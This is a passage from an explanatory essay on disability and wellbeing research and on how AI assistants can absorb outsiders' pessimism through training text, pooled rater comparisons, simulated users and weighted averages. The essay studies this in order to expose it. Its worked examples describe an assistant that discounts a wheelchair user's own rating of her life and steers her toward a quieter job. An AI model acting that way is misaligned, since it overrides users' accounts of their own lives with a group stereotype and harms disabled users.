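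Sometimes outsiders just lack information. In *Sick but satisfied*, people chose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. They were more likely to choose the longer life if the description said they would be highly satisfied with their life or health, and less likely if it said they would have low satisfaction with their health. Adding low satisfaction made no significant difference when the description already included extreme pain, perhaps because people had already assumed they would be dissatisfied. The study measured choices rather than predictions, but the results suggest that outsiders' default assumptions are bleaker for some conditions than for others.

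### Whether a 7 still means a 7

Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, imagine a disabled person who thinks of themselves as "a happy 7, bearing in mind that I am disabled". If many people reason like this, disabled people's average rating will rise even though their lives have not improved. There is some reason to expect this, because *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that people rate their overall health against others of roughly their own age, and that they answer differently when they know they are being surveyed as patients.

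Recalibration is easy to confuse with other reasons a rating could be too high. Patients might exaggerate to please the people who care for them or to avoid seeming to complain, or they might remember the best moments and forget long stretches of mild misery. Riis and colleagues could check for this, because patients who did either should report happier moods from memory than they recorded on the spot. The patients did not. But this check cannot detect recalibration, which would affect both kinds of report equally.

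One way to test for recalibration is to define each point on the scale. If vague labels produce the gap, clear definitions should shrink it. Riis and colleagues report that in their own earlier research the gap was larger on scales with defined points. Another way is to use a measure that doesn't depend on how people interpret a scale, such as asking patients to rank their illness among other misfortunes. *Are They Really That Happy?*, by Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, addresses recalibration directly. Riis and colleagues cite a 2004 manuscript by the same six researchers, in which the gap persisted on scales that recalibration cannot affect.

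Oswald and Powdthavee instead point out that people in their data who have been disabled for years still report lower satisfaction than before, which would be odd if they had reset the scale to suit their new lives. This is evidence only against a complete reset. Someone whose life became 1.5 points worse and who recalibrated by 0.5 would still report a drop of 1 point. Oswald and Powdthavee also repeated their analysis with the GHQ, a questionnaire about psychological distress, and again found a recovery. This gives their argument a little more support, but many GHQ answers compare the past few weeks with what is usual for the person, so the questionnaire can miss a change that has lasted long enough to become usual.

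### Following people before and after

In a famous 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims, the 29 injured participants rated their general happiness at 2.96 out of 5 about a year after the accident, and remembered it as 4.41 before. Many people believe the study proved that people with a spinal cord injury are as happy as ever within a year or two, but Hiller (2023) points out in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*, a philosopher's review of the research, that it did not. The injured participants were still above the midpoint of the scale, and less unhappy than the researchers had expected, but the drop was very large. It may also be exaggerated, since people who are in hospital or new to a wheelchair may remember their old lives as happier than they were.

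Panel surveys avoid this problem by asking the same people about their lives every year, including some who become disabled during the survey. The psychologist Richard Lucas used two, one German and one British. In the German survey, people with a mild disability reported only slightly lower satisfaction afterwards. People with moderate or severe disabilities reported much lower satisfaction, and it did not recover over the following years. People certified as 100% disabled were 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level, according to an *American Psychologist* passage quoted by Econlib. Lost jobs and income explained only a small part of the drop. Lucas found that most people get used to marriage within a couple of years, but he concluded from his results as a whole that "adaptation is not inevitable", as the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*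 reports.

Oswald and Powdthavee used the same two surveys and did find a recovery. Their British analysis covers people who described themselves as long-term sick or disabled and unable to work. It classes a disability as severe if the person also cannot do at least one everyday thing, such as climbing stairs, dressing or walking for ten minutes. Among 61 people who answered five years in a row, average life satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 7 was about 4.8 in the year before they became disabled, 3.7 in the year it happened and 4.1 two years later. The main estimates come from a larger sample and adjust for differences such as age and income.

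| Severity of disability | Immediate effect on life satisfaction | Effect after three years of disability | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | −0.41 | −0.20 | about 50% |
| Severe | −0.60 | −0.41 | about 30% |

Among people who answered in every year, the recovery was larger still: more than 60% for severe disability, and possibly complete for moderate disability.

Oswald and Powdthavee suspect, but are not certain, that different statistical methods explain why the same surveys show both no recovery and a recovery of half. They find the recovery when they compare each person only with that same person in other years. It disappears in a model that also uses differences between people, which they think is closer to Lucas's method. People who later became disabled were already less satisfied than average, with a score of 4.8 in the year before, compared with 5.28 for nondisabled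 people in general. Some had probably been getting ill for a while, and others were worse off for reasons unconnected with their health. In a model that uses differences between people, this earlier disadvantage can look like lasting damage done by the disability.

Other researchers disagree just as widely. Ricardo Pagán-Rodríguez, again using the German survey, found that men's satisfaction five years after the onset of disability did not differ significantly from its level three years before onset. Hiller gives this result less weight because 63% of the men counted as disabled only for reporting poor health two years running, and because men who had since recovered could stay in the sample. In Australia, the 2018 article *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being* found a steep fall in well-being that, by Hiller's account, did not reverse. The article also cites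 British evidence that only a small proportion of working-age people who become disabled remain so for long. A study that keeps people who recover in its sample may therefore count recovery as getting used to a disability, while one that drops them will follow an increasingly ill group.

Like physical recovery, learning a skill can look like adaptation. Oswald and Powdthavee mention a blind person who learns Braille and is happier at the next survey. According to *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, this should count as adaptation, because the term covers coping strategies, judgement and changes in a person's surroundings as well as the dulling of a feeling. Outsiders who forget that blind people can learn Braille are making the same mistake as those who forget that grief fades.

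The woman with the job offer would not count as disabled in the British analysis, because she works. Even within a sample, the average may describe few of the people in it. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (Hashmi, Keating and colleagues, 2024) followed, for up to ten years, 3,724 Australians who reported a disability in 2011. Health-related quality of life stayed high for about 33% of them and low for 36.5%, while it improved for 18.9% and got worse for 11.6%. *Do psychosocial factors modify the negative association between disability and life satisfaction* (Puvill, Kusumastuti and colleagues, 2019) also notes large differences in life satisfaction among older people with disabilities.

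### The lower average and its causes

Hiller looked for studies comparing the wellbeing of disabled and non-disabled people. Ten papers published since 2000 met his criteria, and nearly all of them found lower wellbeing among disabled people. The usual account, by contrast, is that outsiders expect disabled people to be miserable, but disabled people are nearly as happy as anyone else. *Adaptation and illness severity* gives this account and, like Stahl, relies on Albrecht and Devlieger.

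Some of the differences in wellbeing between disabled and nondisabled people are large. In a 1990 survey that Hiller describes, disabled people were more than four times as likely as nondisabled people to be dissatisfied with their lives. Among those with slight disabilities, 86% were satisfied, compared with 49% of those with very severe ones. A study of 21 European countries found a difference in every one. Even in Finland, where disabled people did best, their emotional wellbeing was about half a standard deviation below average. A meta-analysis of spinal cord injury, the condition behind some of the largest gaps, found that people with the injury have a lower quality of life on average than people without it.

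Yet over two-thirds of the disabled people in the 1990 survey were satisfied with their lives. Hiller concludes that disabled people in wealthy countries typically live good lives, though less good on average than other people's. He repeats this in *How Disability Affects Well-being*, a September 2025 summary on the Blog of the APA, and criticises both Barnes and Singer there for not consulting the evidence properly.

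Adults born with certain disabilities are an exception. Studies of adults with cerebral palsy and with spina bifida found them as satisfied as other adults, perhaps because they had formed their identities and preferences with the disability and had no earlier life without it to miss. But children with cerebral palsy, who were also born with their condition, report a lower quality of life than their peers.

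Hiller reports two studies by Eric Emerson and colleagues that come closest to showing how much of the lower average comes from poverty and discrimination. Among Australians aged 15 to 29, differences in background, hardship, money and social support accounted for 74% of the disadvantage on one measure of mental health and 54% on another. In the UK, social factors accounted for 73% of the difference in personal wellbeing. Poverty itself probably accounts for a smaller part, since Lucas found that employment and income explained little of the drop he measured.

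These percentages can overstate or understate the share due to discrimination. Hiller, who has chronic migraines, has missed social events that no host could have adapted to suit him. Pain can also make someone lose a job even when the employer is fair, and a statistical model will then attribute the loss of wellbeing to unemployment. The figures can be too low because a survey that covers income and friends may leave out broken lifts or strangers who stare, so the UK's unexplained 27% can't be assumed to be entirely the effect of people's bodies.

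Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues (2012), in *Explaining the disability paradox*, give circumstances an even larger role. Among 18,760 people in Switzerland, they found that impairment was linked to how people rated their health only indirectly, through circumstances such as social support and paid work, and through limits on daily activities. They illustrate this with Tim, a wheelchair user who has plenty of help from his wife and goes wherever he likes. But their measure of impairment included tiredness and poor sleep, and over 70% of the sample had at least one impairment, so the result may not hold for people like Tim. It also concerns health at a single point in time, not satisfaction with life.

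The evidence on the other side is mostly about pain and poor sleep. Both matter a lot in multiple sclerosis, spinal cord injury and rheumatoid arthritis, and a fairer society would not remove them, though it might make them easier to live with. In the European study, low vitality explained more of the difference in wellbeing than work or social contacts did. But the study counted people as disabled if illness hampered their daily activities, so some of the low vitality followed from the definition. It also found smaller differences in wellbeing in richer countries with better social support, which suggests that circumstances explain part of the gap.

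Hiller concludes that discrimination and lack of accommodation explain a "not-insignificant" part of the lower average, but not all of it. He does not give a percentage, and the studies could not support one. Barnes, who examined the same research in a later book, is more doubtful than Hiller that its findings converge at all.

### Dividing the gap

The four numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that nondisabled people rate their lives at 7.5 on average, disabled people rate theirs at 6.5, and outsiders predict 4.0 for disabled people. Suppose also that recalibration inflates disabled people's ratings by 0.5.

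| Quantity | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between reports and predictions | 6.5 − 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Disabled people's average, corrected for recalibration | 6.5 − 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Real loss | 7.5 − 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Loss that outsiders predict | 7.5 − 4.0 | 3.5 |
| The outsiders' mistake | 3.5 − 1.5 | 2.0 |

The outsiders are right that disabled people's lives go less well on average, but they expect more than twice the real loss. Their mistake accounts for 2.0 of the 2.5 points in the gap, and recalibration for the other 0.5. Someone who trusted the ratings completely would also be wrong, though by less, because the ratings imply a loss of 1.0 points when the real loss is 1.5.

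Recalibration could explain the whole gap only if it inflated the ratings by 2.5 points. Disabled people who answered 6.5 would then be living lives they would once have rated 4. In the dialysis study, recalibration would likewise have had to raise patients' mood ratings by 1.08 points on a scale that spans only four points. The moods they recorded as fairly pleasant on average would then really have been somewhat unpleasant.

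The size of the outsiders' mistake does not depend on what causes the loss. If 73% of the 1.5 points came from social factors such as hardship and isolation, as in the UK study, those factors would account for about 1.1 points and everything else for 0.4. Disabled people's average would still be 6.0, and a prediction of 4.0 would still be 2.0 too low. The same is true if some of the difference existed before the disability. If disabled people would have averaged 7.0 without it, becoming disabled lowered their average by only 1.0, but outsiders who predict 4.0 still underestimate their present lives by 2.0.

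How much of the gap is the outsiders' mistake depends on what they were asked. If they were asked how disabled people would rate their own lives, the right answer is 6.5 and the mistake is the full 2.5 points, because recalibration is part of what they had to predict. A test that asks a language model to predict disabled people's ratings should therefore score it against 6.5. An assistant judging how well its user is actually living would aim for 6.0, if it could determine how much recalibration to allow for. With these numbers, the allowance would lower the 8 reported by the woman with the job offer to 7.5. An assistant that put her at 5 would need another reason to subtract the remaining 2.5 points.

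## How a learning system can take in the mistake

An assistant can learn a low view of disabled people's lives without any developer writing a rule that subtracts points from a wheelchair user's welfare rating. The view can come from text by outsiders, from raters who imagine those lives, or from simulated users who stand in for real ones. The assistant can then apply it to an individual who asks for advice. These sources also reinforce each other, since a belief learned from text affects which answers raters compare and how simulated users behave.

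### Text written mostly by outsiders

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the internet. This training rewards a continuation for being likely, whether or not it is true. If most passages that mention a wheelchair are about tragedy or courage, the model learns to continue a sentence about a wheelchair user with the same themes.

Wheelchair users write plenty of text, but they have little reason to mention the chair when they review a restaurant or complain about a landlord. A model trained on that text then cannot connect these ordinary experiences with wheelchair use. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) makes this argument about identity in general. Online text rarely records who wrote it, and when a passage does name a group, the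 author may well be an outsider.

One study compared answers from four language models with those of 3,200 human participants. Members of a group answered questions such as what it is like to be a person with impaired vision in American society today. Outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, and the models answered in the same role. The study used six measures of similarity for each model. In 18 of the 24 comparisons, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what people with impaired vision wrote. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it dwelt on not being able to see the crowds at the border.

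The models date from 2023, and the group with impaired vision included colour-blind people, so the result is weak evidence of how badly a current model would speak for blind people. It is better evidence of the cause. White people had an even higher count, 23 of 24, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because White people rarely mention being White, which leaves others to write about it. So a model can absorb an outsider's view even if nobody who wrote its training text was hostile. Replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a typical name often brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants, but this method can't be used for blind people, because names don't indicate blindness.

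Predicting likely text also narrows the range of answers a model gives. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. Most of the people with locked-in syndrome who rated their lives were happy, but a large minority were not. A model that always gave the typical answer would misrepresent that minority.

### Raters who imagine the user's life

Developers next collect comparisons. A rater might see the woman's message about the job offer with two possible replies. Advice A takes her 8 as given and compares the two jobs, and advice B recommends the quieter post to save her strength. A rater who has never used a wheelchair has to imagine her days to choose between them. Emergency staff who imagined life with a spinal injury were far too gloomy, as were healthy volunteers who imagined life on dialysis.

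The standard way to learn from such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each reply a reward *r* and assumes that

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The chance that a rater prefers one reply to another is modelled as the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Equal rewards give a chance of 0.5, an advantage of 1 gives 0.73, and an advantage of 3 gives 0.95. The developer adjusts the reward model until its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible, then trains the assistant to produce replies with high rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this procedure treats raters as interchangeable. It models disagreement between them as noise around a shared judgement.

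Suppose disabled raters see A as better by 1, nondisabled raters see it as worse by 1, and 90% of raters are nondisabled.

| Raters | Share of raters | Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 10% | +1 | 0.731 |
| Nondisabled | 90% | −1 | 0.269 |
| Everyone, pooled | 100% | −0.78 (learned) | 0.315 |

The pooled chance of choosing A over B is 0.1 × 0.731 + 0.9 × 0.269, or about 0.32. To reproduce it, a reward model with no information about the raters must set A's reward minus B's to ln(0.315/0.685), or about −0.78. The reward therefore includes the outsiders' belief about her life and puts A 0.78 below B, although the raters who live with a disability put it 1 above.

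More comparisons from the same pool would only make the developer more certain of the wrong number. With 100 comparisons, the estimate would typically differ from −0.78 by about 0.2, and with 10,000 by about 0.02. Errors in both directions would do less damage. If half the outsiders saw A as better by 3 and the other half saw it as worse by 1, the learned reward would put A ahead by about 0.5, which is too little but still favours the right reply.

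Stronger feeling among the disabled raters would hardly help either, because a comparison records which reply a rater chose but not how much it mattered to them. The wheelchair users who scored the draft rule about lighter workloads could at least give it a −5. Even if every disabled rater chose A every time, the pooled chance of choosing A would rise only to 0.34, and A would still score 0.65 below B.

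The reward model scores each reply together with the message it answers. The same nondisabled raters might prefer A for a user who walks. The reward model would then learn to mark A down only when the message mentions a wheelchair, and the assistant would fail a test that compares its replies to the same message with and without the wheelchair.

Later training can make the effect much larger. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(β × difference in rewards), where β sets how strongly the training favours high rewards. If the assistant gave A and B equally often before this training, it would afterwards give A about 32% of the time with β at 1, which matches the raters' choices, and about 2% of the time with β at 5.

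Before training, many developers also discard all but the majority's choice for each pair of replies. If three raters from this pool judged each pair, A would win the majority about 24% of the time, and the learned difference would grow from 0.78 to 1.18. Raters can also choose only between replies that the model has written. If the model learned from its training text to write cautious replies to wheelchair users, raters may rarely see anything like A.

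All these figures are invented, and wheelchair users may well make up less than a tenth of a real pool of raters. There is some real evidence that labelled data reflect an assumption that people are nondisabled. In *Common Sense or Ableism?*, Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) examined 900 questions, each with one answer marked as correct, from three widely used tests of common sense. Five of the researchers, whose disabilities include autism, long COVID and impaired vision, flagged a question if the marked answer would be impossible or extremely unlikely for someone with one of these disabilities.

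About 15.5% of the questions were flagged by at least one annotator with the relevant disability. One question asks what a light breakfast before work would help someone avoid, and the marked answer is a full stomach. For a person with long COVID, which often affects digestion, indigestion may be the more likely answer. Another question asks how to show that you are sad, and the marked answer is a frown, which assumes that people show their feelings on their faces.

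The 15.5% is a generous count. When both annotators with a disability had to agree, the share was at most 2% for each disability in all three tests. Agreement was lowest for impaired vision, perhaps because glasses correct these annotators' sight in most situations. The questions are also about everyday events, not how well anyone's life is going. They show what labellers assume when nobody has mentioned a disability, but the woman in the job-offer case has mentioned hers. Still, a developer who uses such a test to measure progress will mark a model wrong for giving the answer that fits a disabled person.

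### Raters who differ in ways nobody recorded

The worked example is a simple case of a more general result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's training data. Whether a rater is disabled is usually hidden context. The paper proves that, with unlimited data, the standard method ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of beating the others.

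With only two replies, each reply's Borda count is the pooled chance that raters choose it, so A loses because outsiders outnumber disabled raters. With three replies, A can lose even when most raters prefer it. Suppose a third reply, C, tells the woman to consult a doctor before she decides. Wheelchair users, now 60% of the raters, rank the replies A, B, C, and everyone else ranks them B, C, A.

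| Reply | Chance of beating each rival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A (compare the jobs) | 0.6 against B, 0.6 against C | 0.6 |
| B (take the quieter post) | 0.4 against A, 1.0 against C | 0.7 |
| C (see a doctor first) | 0.4 against A, 0.0 against B | 0.2 |

B comes first under Borda count, although 60% of the raters prefer A to B. Halpern and colleagues explain that this method favours replies that nearly everyone finds acceptable over replies that some people love and others dislike. A considerate-sounding warning could easily be a reply that most people find acceptable. So even if most of the raters were disabled, the assistant might not learn their first choice.

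Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary company's assistant for college applicants. Most of the company's customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from poor families. The assistant learns to leave it out, which saves most students a little time but greatly harms poorer students. If the company could measure how much each answer mattered to each student and take the average, the assistant would mention the grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover that average from comparisons between answers alone, however many it has.

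The job offer is harder than the college example in that the nondisabled raters are guessing about someone else's life, while the well-off students are right about what they themselves want to read. Averaging the rewards in the job example gives 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1, or −0.8, which is about as wrong for the woman as the −0.78 from the comparisons. Averaging is a reasonable way to settle a conflict between people's interests, but it does not correct a factual mistake that most of the raters share.

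Much of the work since 2023 is meant to keep disagreement visible. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a spread of possible rewards for each reply, so that the developer can tell from a wide spread that raters disagreed. *MiCRo* (2025) fits several comparison models at once, one for each unrecorded group of raters. In the worked example, it might recover the +1 and the −1 separately, though somebody would still have to decide which to use for the woman. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that gives each rater a personal mixture of a few shared scoring functions and needs very few comparisons from each new person. But if hardly any disabled people helped to fit the shared functions, there may be no mixture of them that captures what the woman cares about.

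Other methods change how the votes count. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time raters take to choose to estimate how strongly they feel, and recovers the average preference of a mixed group, which here would be the −0.8. *Differential Voting* (2026) replaces the usual training objective with ones that approximate other voting rules. That could pick A in the example with three replies, because A beats each rival head to head. With two replies and 90% outsiders, though, any rule that follows the majority picks B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that giving more groups a say changes who votes but doesn't fix how the votes are combined.

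A simpler step is to ask raters whether they are disabled. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, asks its participants this, but its question covers any disability or long-term health condition that affects daily activities. A wheelchair user and somebody with asthma could both answer "yes", and the person with asthma may know no more about using a wheelchair than a rater who answers "no".

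None of these methods can find a mistake that every rater makes. If no rater uses a wheelchair, there is no disagreement to detect, and the reward model will look well supported.

### Simulated users in place of real ones

Recruiting disabled raters takes time and money, while a language model can simulate one immediately. In the prompts printed in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, the model gets a short demographic profile and has to predict a specific person's answer "based only on this profile". When the profile says "wheelchair user", the model can rely only on what it has learned about wheelchair users. Its prediction then looks to the developer like a disabled person's answer.

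Suppose the developer in the worked example replaced the disabled tenth of the raters with simulated disabled raters who chose as outsiders do. The pooled chance of choosing A would fall from 0.32 to 0.27, and the learned difference would grow from 0.78 to 1. The records would still list 10% of the raters as disabled. If the developer then tested the assistant on more simulated wheelchair users, those users might well like its advice.

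Simulated users can also err in the other direction. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had three older models write social media posts as disabled people. At least 96% of these posts were positive, whereas 53% of posts by disabled people on Reddit were negative. Part of the difference arises because a sixth of the Reddit posts came from a forum about depression, and people often post when something has gone wrong. The models still used somewhat gloomier emotional words when writing as disabled people than when writing as people in general. An assistant trained on such simulated users could miss the pain and money worries common in the real posts and still assume that a disability makes life worse.

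Outsiders can shape both a simulation of disabled people and the check on it. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets designers talk to a simulated person with Down syndrome. Three annotators labelled 30 example sentences, GPT-4 generated 500 more from these, and the researchers trained a stereotype detector on the result. The detector scored 99% on stereotypes about Down syndrome, but this measures agreement with the labels, and people with Down syndrome may have objected to different sentences. Ten caregivers and professionals then judged the system, but nobody with Down syndrome did. Wu and colleagues want to involve people with Down syndrome more closely in future.

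Designers have long put on blindfolds to find out what blindness is like, and *NeuroDivSim* (2026) cites evidence that such exercises can make people think disabled people less capable. A sighted person in a blindfold learns what the first few minutes of blindness are like, before a person has adapted or learned new skills. Raters do much the same thing when they imagine a wheelchair user's day.

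### A belief about the group, applied to one person

Once an assistant has a belief about a group, it can use it to correct what a member of the group reports. A common formula is a weighted average:

estimate = w × the person's report + (1 − w) × the believed average for the group

The woman reports 8. If the assistant estimates that wheelchair users average 4 and weights the two figures equally, it rates her at 6. If it estimates that they average 7, it rates her at 7.5. Her report and the formula are the same in both cases, so the 1.5-point difference comes entirely from the estimate for the group.

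The formula is statistically sound, provided the group average is accurate. The right weight depends on how much people in the group differ and how much error their reports contain. Suppose disabled people's wellbeing typically varies by 2 points around the average and a report is typically off by 1 point. The best weight for the report is then 2² / (2² + 1²), or 0.8, so equal weights would rely too much on the group average.

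| Report | Believed group average | Equal weights | Report weighted 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

The last row might be a user with depression, whose low rating the assistant would then take less seriously than it should.

The choice of group also matters. Even the correct average for all disabled people could be too low a starting point for the woman, because she also belongs to the smaller group of wheelchair users who earn their own living and have just had a good job offer.

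Most people who ask for advice never rate their lives, so the assistant has only its estimate of the group's average rating and whatever the message suggests. If that average is 4, its estimate for the person starts at 4.

Further reports from the same person weaken the influence of a wrong belief, unlike further comparisons from outsiders. Suppose the assistant began with equal weights and the woman gave it an 8 on several occasions, each with its own random error. Its estimate would rise from 6 after the first report to 7 after three and 7.6 after nine. An assistant that kept no memory between conversations would return to 6 every time. An assistant would also stay at 6 if it assumed that all her reports shared the same lasting error, for instance because she had adapted and no longer knew what she was missing.

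### What a user's behaviour cannot show

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, an assistant cannot find out whether the woman is making such an error by watching her for longer. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes, but an observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

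Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner turns those wants into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the wants and produce the behaviour anyway. So even an observer who knew what the woman would do in every possible situation could attribute any wants to her, as long as it also attributed suitable mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not help identify what a person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by rote, and another is that they want exactly what they do at every moment and never make a mistake. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that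 is about equally simple, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and always acts in the worst possible way to get it.

Nobody would seriously believe the mirror image. The dispute about disabled users involves much smaller errors, and her behaviour cannot settle it either. The woman's report fits each of these accounts:

| What the assistant assumes about her report | How well it concludes her life is going |
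|---|---|
| She reports accurately | 8 |
| She has adapted, and overstates by 3 | 5 |
| She dislikes boasting, and understates by 1 | 9 |

All three predict that she will say 8 every time the assistant asks. Her choices do not distinguish between them either. If she takes the demanding job, she may have energy to spare, or she may no longer notice how tired she is.

People often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, which they call "normative assumptions". The comparison model also contains one, that raters' errors are random and equally likely to favour either reply. When outsiders all underestimate how good a wheelchair user's life is, the model cannot represent their shared error, so it records the error as something they value.

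A reasonable assumption about the reliability of disabled users' reports is that a disability is not in itself evidence that a person misjudges their own life. The assistant would then expect the same error in a rating of 8 from a wheelchair user as from anyone else, unless it had evidence about the particular person, as it does for the man in the residential home who has never had a say in his day. It could also make a modest allowance for scale recalibration. The assumption covers only reports about the user's present life, not her forecasts about the new job.

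Research can make this assumption more or less plausible. The dialysis patients remembered their week's moods more accurately than the healthy volunteers did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that illness makes people unreliable about their own lives. But that evidence persuades only people who already accept moods as a sign of how well a life is going, and a firm believer in an objective list might not. If developers don't make the assumption explicit, an assistant will still use whatever it has learned about disabled people's judgement, much of it from outsiders.

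### When the mistake stays out

The mistake comes from people's imagination, so it doesn't arise when nobody has to imagine anything. If wheelchair users took a job that involved travel, did it for a year and then rated the advice that led them to it, their ratings would reflect how the job turned out. But even a wheelchair user can make the mistake if she rates the advice as soon as it appears, because she is still guessing about the travel. Ratings of lived outcomes can also leave people out, since those who followed advice to turn the job down never learn what it would have been like.

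Outsiders' views also do little harm when a rater can check the answer. A nondisabled rater can find out whether a hotel has step-free access or whether an acceptance letter gives the right start date without knowing how the woman's days feel. The same is true of most of what disabled people ask assistants, such as how to fix a spreadsheet, as long as the assistant does not bring the disability into its answer.

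Raters who share the user's disability avoid much of the problem, but a blind rater is still an outsider when judging advice to a wheelchair user. Someone who has used a wheelchair for twenty years is also an outsider, to a lesser degree, when judging advice to a person who was injured last week. That rater knows what the later years can be like but may have forgotten the first month.

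## What tests of language models show

A model could pick up outsiders' low estimates from text, raters or simulated users, but only testing can show whether a particular model has done so. The most direct test would be to ask a model how satisfied disabled people are with their lives and compare its answer with their own ratings. Researchers have mostly run tests close to this one, in which models predict the life satisfaction of people in good and poor health, choose between imagined lives, or write about disabled people.

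### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on short profiles of 64,000 people who had taken part in the World Values Survey, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. Each profile listed facts such as the person's age, education, job, health and sense of freedom. The models predicted how each person would rate their life from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the predictions with the actual ratings.

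The researchers compared the models with a regression, a formula that gives each fact a fixed weight. They fitted it to 80% of the respondents and tested it on the rest, where its predictions were off by an average of 1.37 points. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 were off by 1.57 points, Gemma 3 was off by 1.80, and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell in between.

Much of this error is unavoidable, because two people with the same age, income and health can rate their lives at 5 and 8. The models' extra error relative to the regression, 0.20 to 0.43 points, is a better measure of their performance. Even this comparison favours the regression, which was fitted to data from about 51,000 people in the same survey, while the models had no examples. Still, the researchers point out that unemployment or marriage changes life satisfaction by about 0.4 points.

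Pataranutaporn and colleagues calculated how much each fact mattered in people's real ratings and in each model's predictions, because an average error doesn't show whether a model guesses too high or too low. All four models overestimated how much poor health and unemployment lowered people's ratings. They also gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt, and three of them gave too much weight to education.

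The errors about health and freedom can add up. The models would underestimate the satisfaction of a woman in poor health who runs her life as she likes, because they would give too much weight to her health and too little to her freedom. A model would tend to overestimate the satisfaction of a healthy man in a residential home who has no say in when he gets up, because it would give too little weight to his lack of freedom.

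Poor self-rated health is not the same as disability, since some stroke survivors with significant disability called their health good. If the woman with the job offer also calls her health good, the exaggerated penalty for poor health would not affect the prediction for her. It would if a model treated "wheelchair" as a sign of poor health, but the study did not test this. The four models are also old, released in 2024 or early 2025, and two were the small, cheap versions in their families.

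The models overestimated life satisfaction in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe and underestimated it in Mexico and Colombia because they predicted too little difference between countries. After the researchers accounted for individual circumstances, country of residence shifted people's actual ratings by between −2.1 and +1.0 points relative to the United States, while the shifts the models predicted were mostly between −0.5 and +0.5. Giving Claude a fact about Sub-Saharan Africa reduced its error there but did not eliminate it.

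The models' errors followed a similar pattern across individuals. They were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, and smallest for those between 6 and 8. The regression had the same problem, though less severely, because any method that predicts from a profile tends to be less accurate for unusual people. If models understate differences between disabilities as they do differences between countries, they will be too pessimistic about some groups and too optimistic about others.

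### An experiment with invented variables

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that models judge an unfamiliar fact about a person by how similar its wording is to something they already associate with happiness or misery. The researchers tested this with made-up facts, because a model's training data may include research on real ones.

In one of four scenarios, the invented facts were that a person listens to unicorn voices every day and that a person has a dinosaur companion. The researchers had another AI model write fake research papers that linked the unicorn voices to higher life satisfaction and the dinosaur to lower, and they put these papers in the prompt. They also wrote five statements whose wording moved gradually from one invented fact to the other. These included hearing messages from mythical beings, befriending creatures that speak riddles, and keeping an ancient dragon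 as a pet. The fake papers mentioned none of the five.

The models then predicted life satisfaction for people from the survey, each with one of the seven statements added to their profile. The predictions of GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually across the whole series of statements, whereas a model that had learned only what the papers reported should have changed its predictions only for the unicorn voices and the dinosaur. When the researchers swapped the papers' findings, so that the dinosaur made people happy, the trend reversed. Fake papers on unrelated subjects produced no trend. Claude's predictions shifted in the same direction as the other models', but the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

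The researchers conclude that these models treat similar wording as similar meaning. That seems a little harsh to me, since a person who had read only that unicorn voices make people happy might well guess the same about whispering fairies. But the tendency would cause trouble with real disabilities. "Confined to bed" and "uses a wheelchair" often appear in the same kinds of sentence, although a wheelchair lets many people leave the house. A model that has learned to connect the first phrase with misery could extend that connection to the second. Nobody has run the experiment with such phrases. Because the fake papers were in the prompt, the experiment shows how models use new information and only hints at how they learn during training.

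### Choosing between life stories

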